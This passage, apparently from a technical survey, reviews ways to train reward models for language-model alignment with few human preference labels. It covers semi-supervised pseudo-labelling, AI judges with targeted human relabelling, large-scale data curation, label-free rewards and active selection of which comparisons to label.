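Imitation accounts for most of SSPO's gain. SimPO is the closest control because SSPO uses the same loss on its labelled pairs. With 611 comparisons, SSPO beats SimPO by 13.5 points, and 11.9 of those come from imitation. DPO plus imitation comes within 0.5 points of SSPO at both sizes. When each part of the loss had a fixed weight of one half, SSPO scored 26.0% and 29.3%, slightly below DPO plus imitation. SSPO's small lead over DPO plus imitation may therefore come more from the weighting schedule than from the pseudo-labels.

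The paper's examples suggest the same thing. When asked how to sew on a button, a model trained with KTO, one of the other methods, answered in two sentences, while the SSPO model gave numbered steps and a list of supplies, much like an UltraChat answer to nearly the same question. This information about answer format is useful, but it came from whoever wrote the UltraChat answer. A developer whose pool contains only prompts would have to generate the responses with the model being trained, which would give it much less to imitate.

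Increasing the labels a hundredfold, to all 61,135 comparisons, raised SSPO's win rate by 5.7 points to 32.4%, against 26.2% for SPA. That gain is less than half of what the pool added to SimPO with the fewest labels. The experiments use one pool size per dataset, so they don't support the paper's concluding claim that SSPO scales well with more unpaired data.

### A toy task with random labels

The paper also tests SSPO on an artificial task where the right answer is known. Each prompt has ten random words, and the shortest word is better than the longest. The reward model is GPT-2 small, and the pool has 1,000 unlabelled responses. The table gives accuracy on test pairs, first with correct labels and then with the choice reversed in half of the labelled pairs.

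| Method and labels | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 74.3% | 77.7% | 84.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| SSPO, correct labels | 84.1% | 87.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| DPO, half reversed | 57.1% | 56.7% | 55.4% | not tested | not tested |
| SSPO, half reversed | 75.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | not tested | not tested |

When its labels are correct, the pool helps considerably with seed sets of up to 100 pairs and makes no difference from 1,000 pairs on. Singh and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, because a large enough seed set already contains what the pool could add.

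The last row, where half the labels are reversed, is much stranger. The seed set then contains as much evidence for long words as for short ones, so a method that learned only from those labels should average 50%, yet SSPO reaches 75.7% with ten pairs. No method can recover a preference from labels that contain no information about it, so this result can't be robustness to noise, which is how the paper presents it.

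The accuracy must come from somewhere else. GPT-2 may initially give short words a higher probability, since they are usually more common. SSPO's reward is based on probability, so its pseudo-labels would reinforce that tendency. The pool might also contain more good responses than bad ones. Or the result could be luck, because a run with only ten labels can easily drift in either direction. Tuning could add to this, because the team chose the learning rate and schedule separately for each setting, which would have favoured lucky runs if the validation labels were correct.

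If the accuracy came from the starting model or the pool, we would expect it to fall as labels increase, as it did from 75.7% to 56.3%, because more random labels would pull the model away from a tendency that happened to be right. If the starting tendency were wrong for the task, the same mechanism would be confirmation bias.

### Why one threshold needs comparable scores

A single threshold for all prompts works only if scores are comparable across prompts, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The reward model orders both pairs correctly, but any threshold that accepts both preferred responses also accepts the rejected response that scored 100.

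Smaller shifts also reduce accuracy on single responses. The model that orders 75% of pairs correctly places 68% of single responses on the right side of the best threshold. If both scores for each prompt also move by the same random shift, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, accuracy on pairs stays at 75% but accuracy on single responses falls to 58%. SSPO is vulnerable to this problem because its reward is an average log-probability. The words of a standard factual answer are usually easier to predict than those of a poem, so a single threshold may favour factual answers over poems regardless of how people rate them.

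PerSPL, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, centres the scores with this penalty on each labelled pair:

$$0.01\left(\frac{r^{+}+r^{-}}{2}\right)^2$$

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Full centring would turn both (101, 100) and (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), so that a threshold of zero separates them. They prove that when we compare a preferred response with a rejected response from another prompt, the expected logistic loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair means. Pulling those means together therefore tightens the guarantee, provided that the model still orders the labelled pairs well.

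After centring, a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both have a mean score of zero, so the worse of the two excellent answers gets a negative score. The score then measures how good a response is compared with typical responses to that prompt. This makes sense if the pool's responses come from the same sources as the labelled ones, but less sense if they are generally better or worse.

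### A separate calibration for each user

PerSPL learns a separate reward for each user from a few dozen comparisons per person. The users share one pool of single responses, and the same response can be pseudo-labelled good for one user and bad for another.

To assign these labels, PerSPL fits an isotonic regression for each user. This is a step function that never decreases, and it estimates the probability that the user preferred a response with a given score. Suppose a user's labelled responses score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the user preferred those at −1, 1 and 2. The outcomes are then 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. They drop from the second to the third, so the method averages those two and gets 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, a pool response that scores 1.5 gets a good label, one at −2.5 gets a bad label, and one at −0.5 gets none.

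PerSPL then trains on the labelled pairs and the pseudo-labels together, with 60% to 80% of the weight on the labelled pairs in the main experiments. It limits confirmation bias by using only the human labels for calibration and by starting the trainable part of the reward model from random weights in every round. Errors can still carry over from one round to the next through the pseudo-labels.

The filter had little effect. On one dataset, lowering the threshold to 0.5, which effectively admits every response, reduced accuracy by only 0.19 points. This may be because isotonic regression assigns a probability of 100% to any pool response that outscores all of a user's rejected responses, even if the user has labelled only ten pairs.

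Xu and colleagues tested each part of the method separately. They simulated users with different priorities from the human ratings of responses in HelpSteer2, while the Reddit data contains real people's choices between summaries. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from users seen in training.

| Training | HelpSteer2, similar users | HelpSteer2, varied users | Reddit, 100 labels per user | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
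|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.9% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| Labels and centring | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Labels and pseudo-labels | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| All three | 71.6% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring alone barely changed accuracy, because it affects only comparisons across prompts. The same pool could therefore help or harm, depending on a property of the reward model that accuracy on pairs doesn't measure.

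How centring produces this effect is less certain. In separate tests on models trained only on labels, centring reduced the loss on comparisons across prompts for both datasets. It also raised the accuracy of the most confident tenth of pseudo-labels by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2. On Reddit, where centring made the larger difference to the final result, that accuracy fell by 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The explanation may be right for both datasets, but the Reddit measurement doesn't confirm it.

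The gains are modest for pools of 50,000 and almost 150,000 responses. They are also smaller for new users, for whom PerSPL learns only a few weights from 10 to 50 comparisons each. With centring, pseudo-labels added between 0.0 and 0.6 points for these users, and the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of the four settings.

But more human labels didn't help much either. On Reddit, the labels-only model was no better with 150 labels per user than with 100. All these models use the frozen features of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained on a great many preferences. Each user's labels only adapt it to that person's taste, so the experiments don't show how many labels a reward model needs when it starts from an ordinary language model.

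### When other models wrote the pool

Developers usually collect labels on responses from one set of models and later generate a pool with another. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users. The labelled responses came from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers replaced a growing share of the pool with responses from two other models, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. Because accuracy on this benchmark is normally close to its ceiling, they reversed 20% of the labels to leave room for improvement. The table shows the gain over training on the labels alone, in percentage points.

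| Share of the pool from other models | Users in training | New users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.25 | 2.17 | 3.21 |
| 25% | 4.13 | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| 50% | 3.24 | 1.05 | 2.14 |
| 75% | 2.27 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 1.54 | −0.21 | 0.66 |

When none of the pool came from the original six models, the average gain was still positive but four-fifths smaller, and new users no longer benefited. The 95% interval for the average gain excluded zero in every row. The two substitutes were chatbots of the same generation as the original six. A policy during reinforcement learning may write responses that differ much more from the labelled ones, so a developer using those responses as a pool should expect a gain closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

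## AI judges and label-free rewards as substitutes for human labels

An AI judge adds information from outside the seed set, unlike a reward model that generates its own labels for the pool. It learned about people's preferences from web text and often from preference data that another developer paid for. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that even rewards that avoid human evaluation may depend on references, rules or environments that people created. An AI judge also depends on people, but they contributed earlier and the developer didn't choose them.

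### Errors that volume can and cannot fix

Whether a large pool makes up for a judge's mistakes depends on how those mistakes are distributed. Suppose two judges each agree with people on 75% of pairs. The first makes random errors, so it agrees with people 75% of the time on every kind of pair. The second is biased, and agrees with people 90% of the time on three-quarters of the kinds of pair but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because people want short answers there and the judge favours long ones.

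A reward model trained on many labels for one kind of pair learns to rank the responses the way most of those labels do. The table shows how often the majority label is correct, averaged over all kinds of pair.

| Judge labels per kind of pair | Random errors | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 95% | 77% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75% |

With 101 labels, the random errors have almost no effect, but the biased judge's majority is wrong on a quarter of the kinds of pair. On those kinds, adding labels makes the majority less accurate. A single label is right 30% of the time, the majority of nine is right 10% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost never right. A developer can't tell from the overall agreement rate of 75% which judge they have.

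Human labels can correct the bias, but the number needed depends on which pairs people relabel. Suppose the judge has labelled 4,000 pairs, including 1,000 of a kind it usually gets wrong, and 700 of those 1,000 labels are wrong. If people always choose correctly, replacing 201 of the wrong labels makes most of the 1,000 correct. A developer who doesn't know where the errors are and relabels pairs at random has to replace about 1,140 labels to get the same result, because most of the relabelled pairs are ones the judge already handles well.

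### Sending people to the doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find the wrong labels at Microsoft. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method works as follows:

1. An AI judge, in most experiments GPT-4o, labels every pair. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
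2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. The developer sorts the pairs by how far the reward model puts the judge's choice ahead.
3. At the top of the list, the reward model strongly agrees with the judge. Near the bottom it is undecided or disagrees, which suggests that the label conflicts with the judge's other labels or that the pair lacks the features that usually explain them. People label pairs from this region. At the very bottom, where the disagreement is strongest, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
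4. The next training set contains the human labels, each repeated several times, and the judge's labels from the upper part of the list. It leaves out doubtful labels that nobody has checked.
5. A new reward model trains on this set, and the process repeats from the sorting step.

The team ran this loop on a random quarter of the data. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. The team then relabelled the full dataset with the final reward model and trained on the result, which raised accuracy to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR. Each targeted label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on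 HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

Another experiment shows how easily an AI judge's errors can outweigh human labels. It ran for five rounds, and people labelled 1% of the full dataset in each.

| Training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Five rounds with human labels, neither repeating them nor dropping doubtful judge labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
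| Five rounds of the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the loop is a form of self-training and gains almost nothing. Adding human labels without the other two measures also barely helps, because the judge's wrong labels stay in the training set and outnumber the corrections.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies' answers with those of the starting model. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on RLTHF's labels won 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%. The team attributes the higher win rates to RLTHF filtering out noisy human labels. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels alone had the lowest win rate on both datasets, which suggests that RLTHF's advantage didn't come simply from the AI evaluator favouring the same answers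 as GPT-4o.

The accuracy figures may not hold for noisier preferences. With annotators as noisy as InstructGPT's, even a perfect reward model can predict only about 84% of individual choices. An accuracy of 91.8% is possible only because the test labels were more consistent than InstructGPT's.

The sorting step may also miss errors that the judge makes consistently on a whole kind of pair, because it looks for labels that conflict with the judge's other labels. The reward model learns such an error and places those pairs near the top of the list. As a safeguard, people check a sample from the top, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data, and the developer rewrites the judge's prompt if they often disagree with the judge's labels. The team didn't encounter this kind of error, so their experiments don't show how well the safeguard works.

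### Growing the pool with and without human guidance

RLTHF used two datasets that people had already labelled. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI, used a much larger pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Nearly all of them contain text written by language models. The pairs already had labels, but few came from people, so the labels were cheap and their quality was unknown.

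The team started with 80,000 pairs. For each pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge the responses. Annotators verified pairs using these notes, search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained the reward model on pairs labelled by AI judges, which it called silver, and used the human-verified pairs, which it called gold, to test the model and guide the judges.

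The first stage of curation covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For every gold pair that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the pool. They retrieved fewer when the model was right, for example four if it gave the correct choice a probability of 60% and one if it gave 90%. Several AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples, and the team combined the judges' votes. People kept verifying pairs in every round.

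The second stage involved no people. The team trained another reward model on gold pairs only. They kept a pair from the rest of the pool if its label agreed with this gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The two stages kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. When people checked a sample from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals.

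The table shows average scores over several benchmarks for an early version with 16 million pairs, measured as pairs accumulated in the first stage.

| Labels used for training | Seed | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
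| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed and reused | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The team then added 12 million pairs from the second stage. With the pairs' original labels, the reward model did no better than the one trained on the seed. When the team used human judgements to curate the pairs, the score kept rising, and this stage brought the largest gains of the process. The first 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

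The comparison without human guidance stopped after the first stage, so we don't know whether another 12 million pairs would have let it catch up. Its score rose by about three points over the eight rounds, a larger gain than with the original labels. But the score changed little over the last two rounds, when it was already almost five points behind the version with human guidance and almost nine behind the version that also reversed labels.

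Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the number of human-verified pairs below 500,000. The number was probably much lower, roughly 80,000 to 120,000, because they also report that fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so the total cost would have been roughly $8,000 to $80,000. If there were 100,000 human labels, the final training set had one for every 260 pairs.

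How people worked mattered as much as whether they were involved. In a test on the first round, filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Giving them the notes raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol with search engines and AI chatbots raised it to 3.2, so most of the benefit in that test depended on these tools.

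### Rewards without any preference labels

Several recent methods remove the seed set as well. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes comparisons out of web pages. It cuts each text in two and treats the real second half as the preferred response to the first half, and the second halves of other texts in the same batch as rejected responses. A batch of 32 texts yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The reward model trains on them with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps all scores near zero.

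The rejected responses have to be hard to tell from the real one. Cutting texts only at sentence ends reduced the gain on RewardBench 2 from 7.7 points to 0.8. Fan and colleagues suggest that cutting anywhere works better because a batch can then contain neighbouring passages from the same page, whose continuations are easy to confuse.

The 7.7 points came from training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 million tokens of maths pages. The resulting reward model scored 36.2% on a test where, for most questions, a guess has about a 25% chance of being right. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on a Llama model of the same size scores 74.7%. With an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the web-text method reached 57.0%, compared with 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

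The difference was much smaller when the reward models trained policies to solve maths problems. The table gives the share of test problems that two Llama policies solved in MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school problems).

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
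| Qwen 7B with an untrained scoring layer | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The web-text reward model beats at least one Skywork model in three of the four columns. Its largest gain was 15.2 points, for the smaller policy on MATH, but a reward model with a random, untrained scoring layer (second row) gained 13.1 points there. Training on web text added between 0.7 and 2.1 points over the untrained layer in every column, so these results are weak evidence that it can replace preference labels.

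Training a reward model on web text may work better as preparation for human labels than as a substitute for them. Training on a mixture of four preference datasets raised the RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points when the starting point was the plain 3-billion-parameter Llama model, by 10.4 points when it was the web-text reward model, and by 13.1 points when it was the version of Llama that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. Fan and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback, not replace it.

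### A larger pool of edited captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, applies the idea to images. They took captions from the web and in most cases changed one detail, such as the colour of a fence. The original caption counts as the preferred response and the altered one as rejected. The researchers left the vision-language model Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a weighted sum of its internal features, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version.

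With the largest version of Qwen3-VL, this reward model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of judgements about images, against 65.8% for GPT-4o. It was about level with GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. But GPT-4o is an old model, and on one of those two benchmarks Qwen3-VL itself scored 64.6% when asked to judge the responses, against 59.9% for the reward model built on its features. Human labels also played a small part, because the team used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer's features to read. On one version of the model, that choice made a difference of 5.8 points.

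Training on four times as many pairs, or for twice as long, changed the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points. The model has so few weights to learn that a few thousand comparisons may be enough to determine them, and more comparisons of the same kind add no information about other qualities.

Changing which comparisons the reward model trained on had a larger effect. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on different quarters of the edited captions. The models scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main benchmark, and 72.0% and 78.4% on judging whether a response described things that weren't in the image.

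How the reward models treated length was even less predictable. On a set of safety questions where the score depends largely on response length, the reward model built on the smallest Qwen3-VL scored 99.8%, while one built on a larger version by the same method scored 18.7%. One favoured longer responses and the other shorter ones. Two-thirds of the edited captions were exactly as long as the originals, so the training data gave little indication of which was better.

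The team got captions with fewer invented objects by training the reward model on the policy's own mistakes instead of edits. An automatic checker compared the objects mentioned in each caption with a list of those in the image, and the reward model learned to separate captions that passed from captions that failed. Using this reward model to choose among 16 captions lowered the rate of invented objects by 5.1 points compared with the policy's default caption. However, the reward model scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% for the model trained on edits. The same checker also measured the improvement, so the result applies to invented objects, not to caption quality in general.

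### Another model's likelihood as the reward

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a second language model, the verifier, instead of training a reward model. The verifier computes the probability of each token in the policy's response, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The policy therefore learns to write text to which the verifier assigns high probability. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, without its labels.

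The paper tested cross-model entropy on small policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters, with a version of Google's Gemma as the verifier and two newer AI judges to compare the answers. A trained Qwen policy beat the model it started from in 71.4% of comparisons. The strongest test of whether the method can replace labels used OLMo, an open model that also has a version trained with DPO on preference labels. The starting model won 40.8% of comparisons with the DPO version, and training with cross-model entropy raised this to 44.0%. That closed about a third of the gap to parity, which would be 50%, although the paper describes the result as matching DPO.

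Part of the improvement did not depend on the verifier's training. When the researchers replaced the verifier with a network of random weights, the Qwen policy still beat its starting point in 55.8% of comparisons. All the real verifiers produced higher win rates, and the more capable ones generally produced the largest gains. We would expect this if the policy is learning to imitate the verifier. Google had already tuned Gemma to follow instructions, so any human preferences Gemma learned from that tuning can reach the policy through its probabilities. Gorbett and Shirazi also warn that longer training could make a policy drift towards the verifier's style.

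*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on the feedback users write in real conversations, without annotated pairs. Its models, which have 4 or 8 billion parameters, did about as well on benchmarks as conventional reward models, and better than some with 70 billion parameters.

### The case that strong judges are enough

The best evidence for doing without human labels comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who also found those labels very useful. The combined votes of all their AI judges averaged 86.0% over seven benchmarks, about the same as their 8-billion-parameter reward model (85.8%). Annotators working without AI tools reproduced 81% of the gold labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones, while AI judges with human-labelled examples reproduced 93% and 84%. The team also found language models more reliable than its annotators for maths and code.

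The judges that added only 0.1 points on their own, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. The team could not afford to repeat the experiment with the best reasoning models of the time. Judges have improved a great deal since then, so human guidance may now add less than those results suggest.

However, the ensemble's strength was finding correct answers. It scored 89.6% to the reward model's 83.4% on pairs where one answer is verifiably right, but 75.7% to the reward model's 77.3% on pairs where users of a public chatbot site had chosen the answer they liked better. The AI judges that did well on the gold labels also had human labels in their prompts. Without those labels, the judges reproduced only 75% of the objective gold labels and 63% of the subjective ones, fewer than unaided people did. People had also used chatbots to produce the gold labels, which probably favoured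 the AI judges in the comparison.

A better judge can reduce the number of human labels needed, with little effect on final accuracy. In the RLTHF experiments, replacing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini lowered initial accuracy by 2.6 points on HH-RLHF and 5.6 on TL;DR. After people had labelled 10% of the data, the difference was 0.4 points or less on both. Developers still use human labels. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, fits a 72-billion-parameter reward model to human preference pairs.

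### What a seed set still supplies

Some information about preferences is unavailable to an AI judge, however capable it is. Suppose one developer builds an assistant for emergency doctors, who want a two-line answer, and another builds one for medical students, who want the reasoning. The two developers need opposite labels for the same pair of responses. A judge that sees only the prompt and the responses gives both developers the same label, so it is wrong for one of them. A written instruction would solve this problem, and RLTHF's first step includes one. Human labels are more useful where people's choices follow a pattern that nobody has noticed or can put into words.

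Learning only these departures from the judge could take far fewer labels than learning a full reward function. Suppose the judge's scores match people's preferences except on k qualities, such as length or formality. The developer can hold those scores fixed and fit k additional weights to the seed set. The minimum of 16 labels per dimension then applies to k instead of d, so ten qualities need at least 160 labels, compared with 65,536 for 4,096 features. The developer has to know which qualities to include, and the judge has to be right about everything else.

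Large public datasets may not show where some users' preferences differ from the majority's. In the Skywork project, annotators prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this protocol may miss minority preferences. A developer whose users hold such preferences would need labels from those users, even if the AI judge agreed with most people almost all the time.

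Developers can also use the seed set to check the judge and, when they use the judge for evaluation, to help correct its errors statistically. The biased judge at the start of this section would agree with about 15 of 50 human labels on one of the kinds of pair that it gets wrong, whereas a judge that was right 90% of the time would agree with about 45. That difference is large enough to reveal the bias, provided that the developer checks that kind of pair.

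## Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer who pays for human labels has to decide which prompts to use, which two responses to show for each, and whether to collect all the labels before training or in rounds, with new responses as the policy changes. Most of the bounds so far assume random prompts, random pairs and a single round, and each of these defaults can waste labels.

### Planning every comparison in advance

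Statisticians call the problem of choosing measurements before making them optimal design. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply it to the linear reward model. The developer generates several responses to each prompt in the pool, computes the feature difference z for every pair of responses to the same prompt, and chooses n pairs to send to annotators. Once the labels arrive, an error bound like the one from Zhu and colleagues places the true weights θ*, with high probability, in a region around the estimate θ̂:

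$$(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top V(\theta^*-\hat\theta)\le c^2,\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

Here c is a constant that grows roughly like √d. The region is an ellipsoid, and each label shrinks it in the direction of that pair's z. Its shape depends on which pairs people compare, but not on which responses they prefer, so the developer can plan all the comparisons before collecting any labels.

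The error in the estimated reward difference for a pair is at most c√(zᵀV⁻¹z). An optimal design consists of the n comparisons that minimize the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z in the pool. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, this minimum is d/n regardless of the number of prompts, ignoring λ and rounding.

Under random sampling, d/n is the average over the pool, and the value for rare kinds of pair can be much higher. The earlier figure of 54,000 labels for 50 dimensions was calculated as if every pair were covered as well as a typical one. With optimal design, even the worst-covered pair is covered that well, as long as annotators are about equally likely to choose either response.

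The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds a good allocation of labels to pairs. It starts with equal weight on every pair, finds the pair with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, moves some weight to it, and repeats. The final weights determine how many labels to collect on each pair, which can be more than one. Scheid and colleagues prove that with this allocation the loss on the worst prompt is of order d/√n, up to logarithms, and that no method can do appreciably better in the worst case.

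The best comparisons to label may involve bad responses. Two excellent answers with almost the same features have a z near zero, so a choice between them gives almost no information about the weights. Scheid and colleagues point out that asking annotators to compare two bad responses does no harm, because no user sees them.

### A feature that matters for 5% of prompts

Suppose 95% of the pairs in a pool differ by one unit in a common feature, and the other 5% differ by one unit in a rare feature. The developer can collect 1,000 labels. Annotators are about equally likely to choose either response, so the variance of each feature's estimated weight is 4 divided by the number of labelled pairs that differ in that feature.

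| Allocation | Labels on common feature | Labels on rare feature | Variance, common | Variance, rare | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 950 | 50 | 0.0042 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Lowest average | 813 | 187 | 0.0049 | 0.0214 | 0.0057 |

The optimal design splits the labels evenly between the two features. Compared with random sampling, this cuts the variance of the rare feature's weight tenfold and raises the common feature's by a factor of 1.9, while the average variance over the pool stays the same. Random sampling would need 10,000 labels to estimate the rare feature's weight equally well. A developer who cares only about the average would do better to put about 187 labels on the rare feature, which lowers the average variance by 28%.

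The calculation doesn't account for whether people care about the rare feature. If they don't, the even split wastes 450 labels. With 4,096 features, an optimal design would spread labels over many directions that have no effect on preferences. It would also tend to select unusual responses, such as garbled text, because their features lie furthest from the rest. The method therefore works better with a short list of features that plausibly affect preferences than with the raw output of a language model.

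### Close calls and uncertain ones

Once a reward model has some labels, its predictions can guide the choice of the next ones. A common rule is to label the pairs with the smallest margin, or difference in predicted reward. The Fisher information in a label, p(1 − p)zzᵀ, supports this rule. At a reward difference of 3, people choose the better response 95% of the time, and the label provides less than a fifth as much information as one on an evenly matched pair with the same z.

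A small predicted margin can have several causes. The two responses may be almost identical, which makes the label nearly useless. They may have different strengths that people value about equally, so a label helps to estimate how people weigh those strengths. Or the reward model may not have learned enough to predict that people would strongly prefer one of the two.

Some researchers avoid close pairs because the labels may be noisy. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to pairs with a small margin under any of its reward sources, treating them as ambiguous. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained small networks on comparisons and found that losses on clean test data rose as the training labels became less consistent. It recommends considering a filter to remove ambiguous pairs.

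That experiment shows that noise does harm, but not that labels on close pairs are less useful than labels on clear ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the factor p(1 − p) already accounts for the noise, and labels on close pairs are still more useful. The objection is stronger if annotators decide close pairs for reasons that the features don't capture, or if a large network memorises each label.

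The advice also depends on which model computes the margin. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) explains that earlier work favoured large margins under a separate reward model, or small margins under the policy's own DPO reward. These rules often conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the separate reward model preferred a wrong answer, while the policy's reward favoured the correct one (−3.4 against −8.9). *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) argues that margins are incomplete because they don't distinguish two good responses from two bad ones. It sorts prompts by both the average and variance of their responses' scores.

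### Experiments with margins

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested choosing pairs by margin on Llama 3 8B. After some initial preference training, the model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt. The team labelled one pair per prompt, choosing the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin or a random pair. Labelling the smallest-margin pairs produced the best policy, followed by random pairs and then the largest-margin pairs.

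The order was the same when they selected pairs across the whole collection. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 even lowered the policy's win rate. Before this training, the model ranked about 55% of the small-margin pairs correctly and 61% to 63% of the large-margin ones, so it had more errors to correct among the small-margin pairs. However, a gold reward model supplied the labels without added noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether small-margin pairs would still work best with inconsistent annotators.

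A more recent test found almost no benefit from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, which collects labels on the policy's own responses during training. Its selection rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest margins. This rule did not consistently beat choosing pairs at random with any of several judges, including versions of GPT-5, and it made each cycle of labelling and training about 20 times slower.

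Active selection prevented some failures. When Gemma 2B was trained to give harmless answers using randomly selected comparisons, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. The stronger models benefited much less.

This is good evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence against active selection in general. Yang and colleagues had already found that choosing pairs with large margins does worse than choosing pairs at random, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one method.

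### Measuring uncertainty with gradients

*ActiveDPO*, by Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), adapts the idea behind optimal design to a language model whose features change during training. For each pair of responses, z is the gradient of the difference in the policy's DPO reward with respect to the model's parameters. The method selects the pair with the largest √(zᵀV⁻¹z) for labelling and adds it to V before it is labelled.

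The immediate update prevents a batch from filling with near-duplicates. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and every gradient has length 1, so every pair scores 1. After the method selects one pair, an identical pair scores only 0.71, while a pair with a perpendicular gradient still scores 1. To limit computation, the method uses gradients for a small set of added parameters and compresses them to 8,192 numbers. It also scales the gradients to equal length, because otherwise the length of a response could affect the choice.

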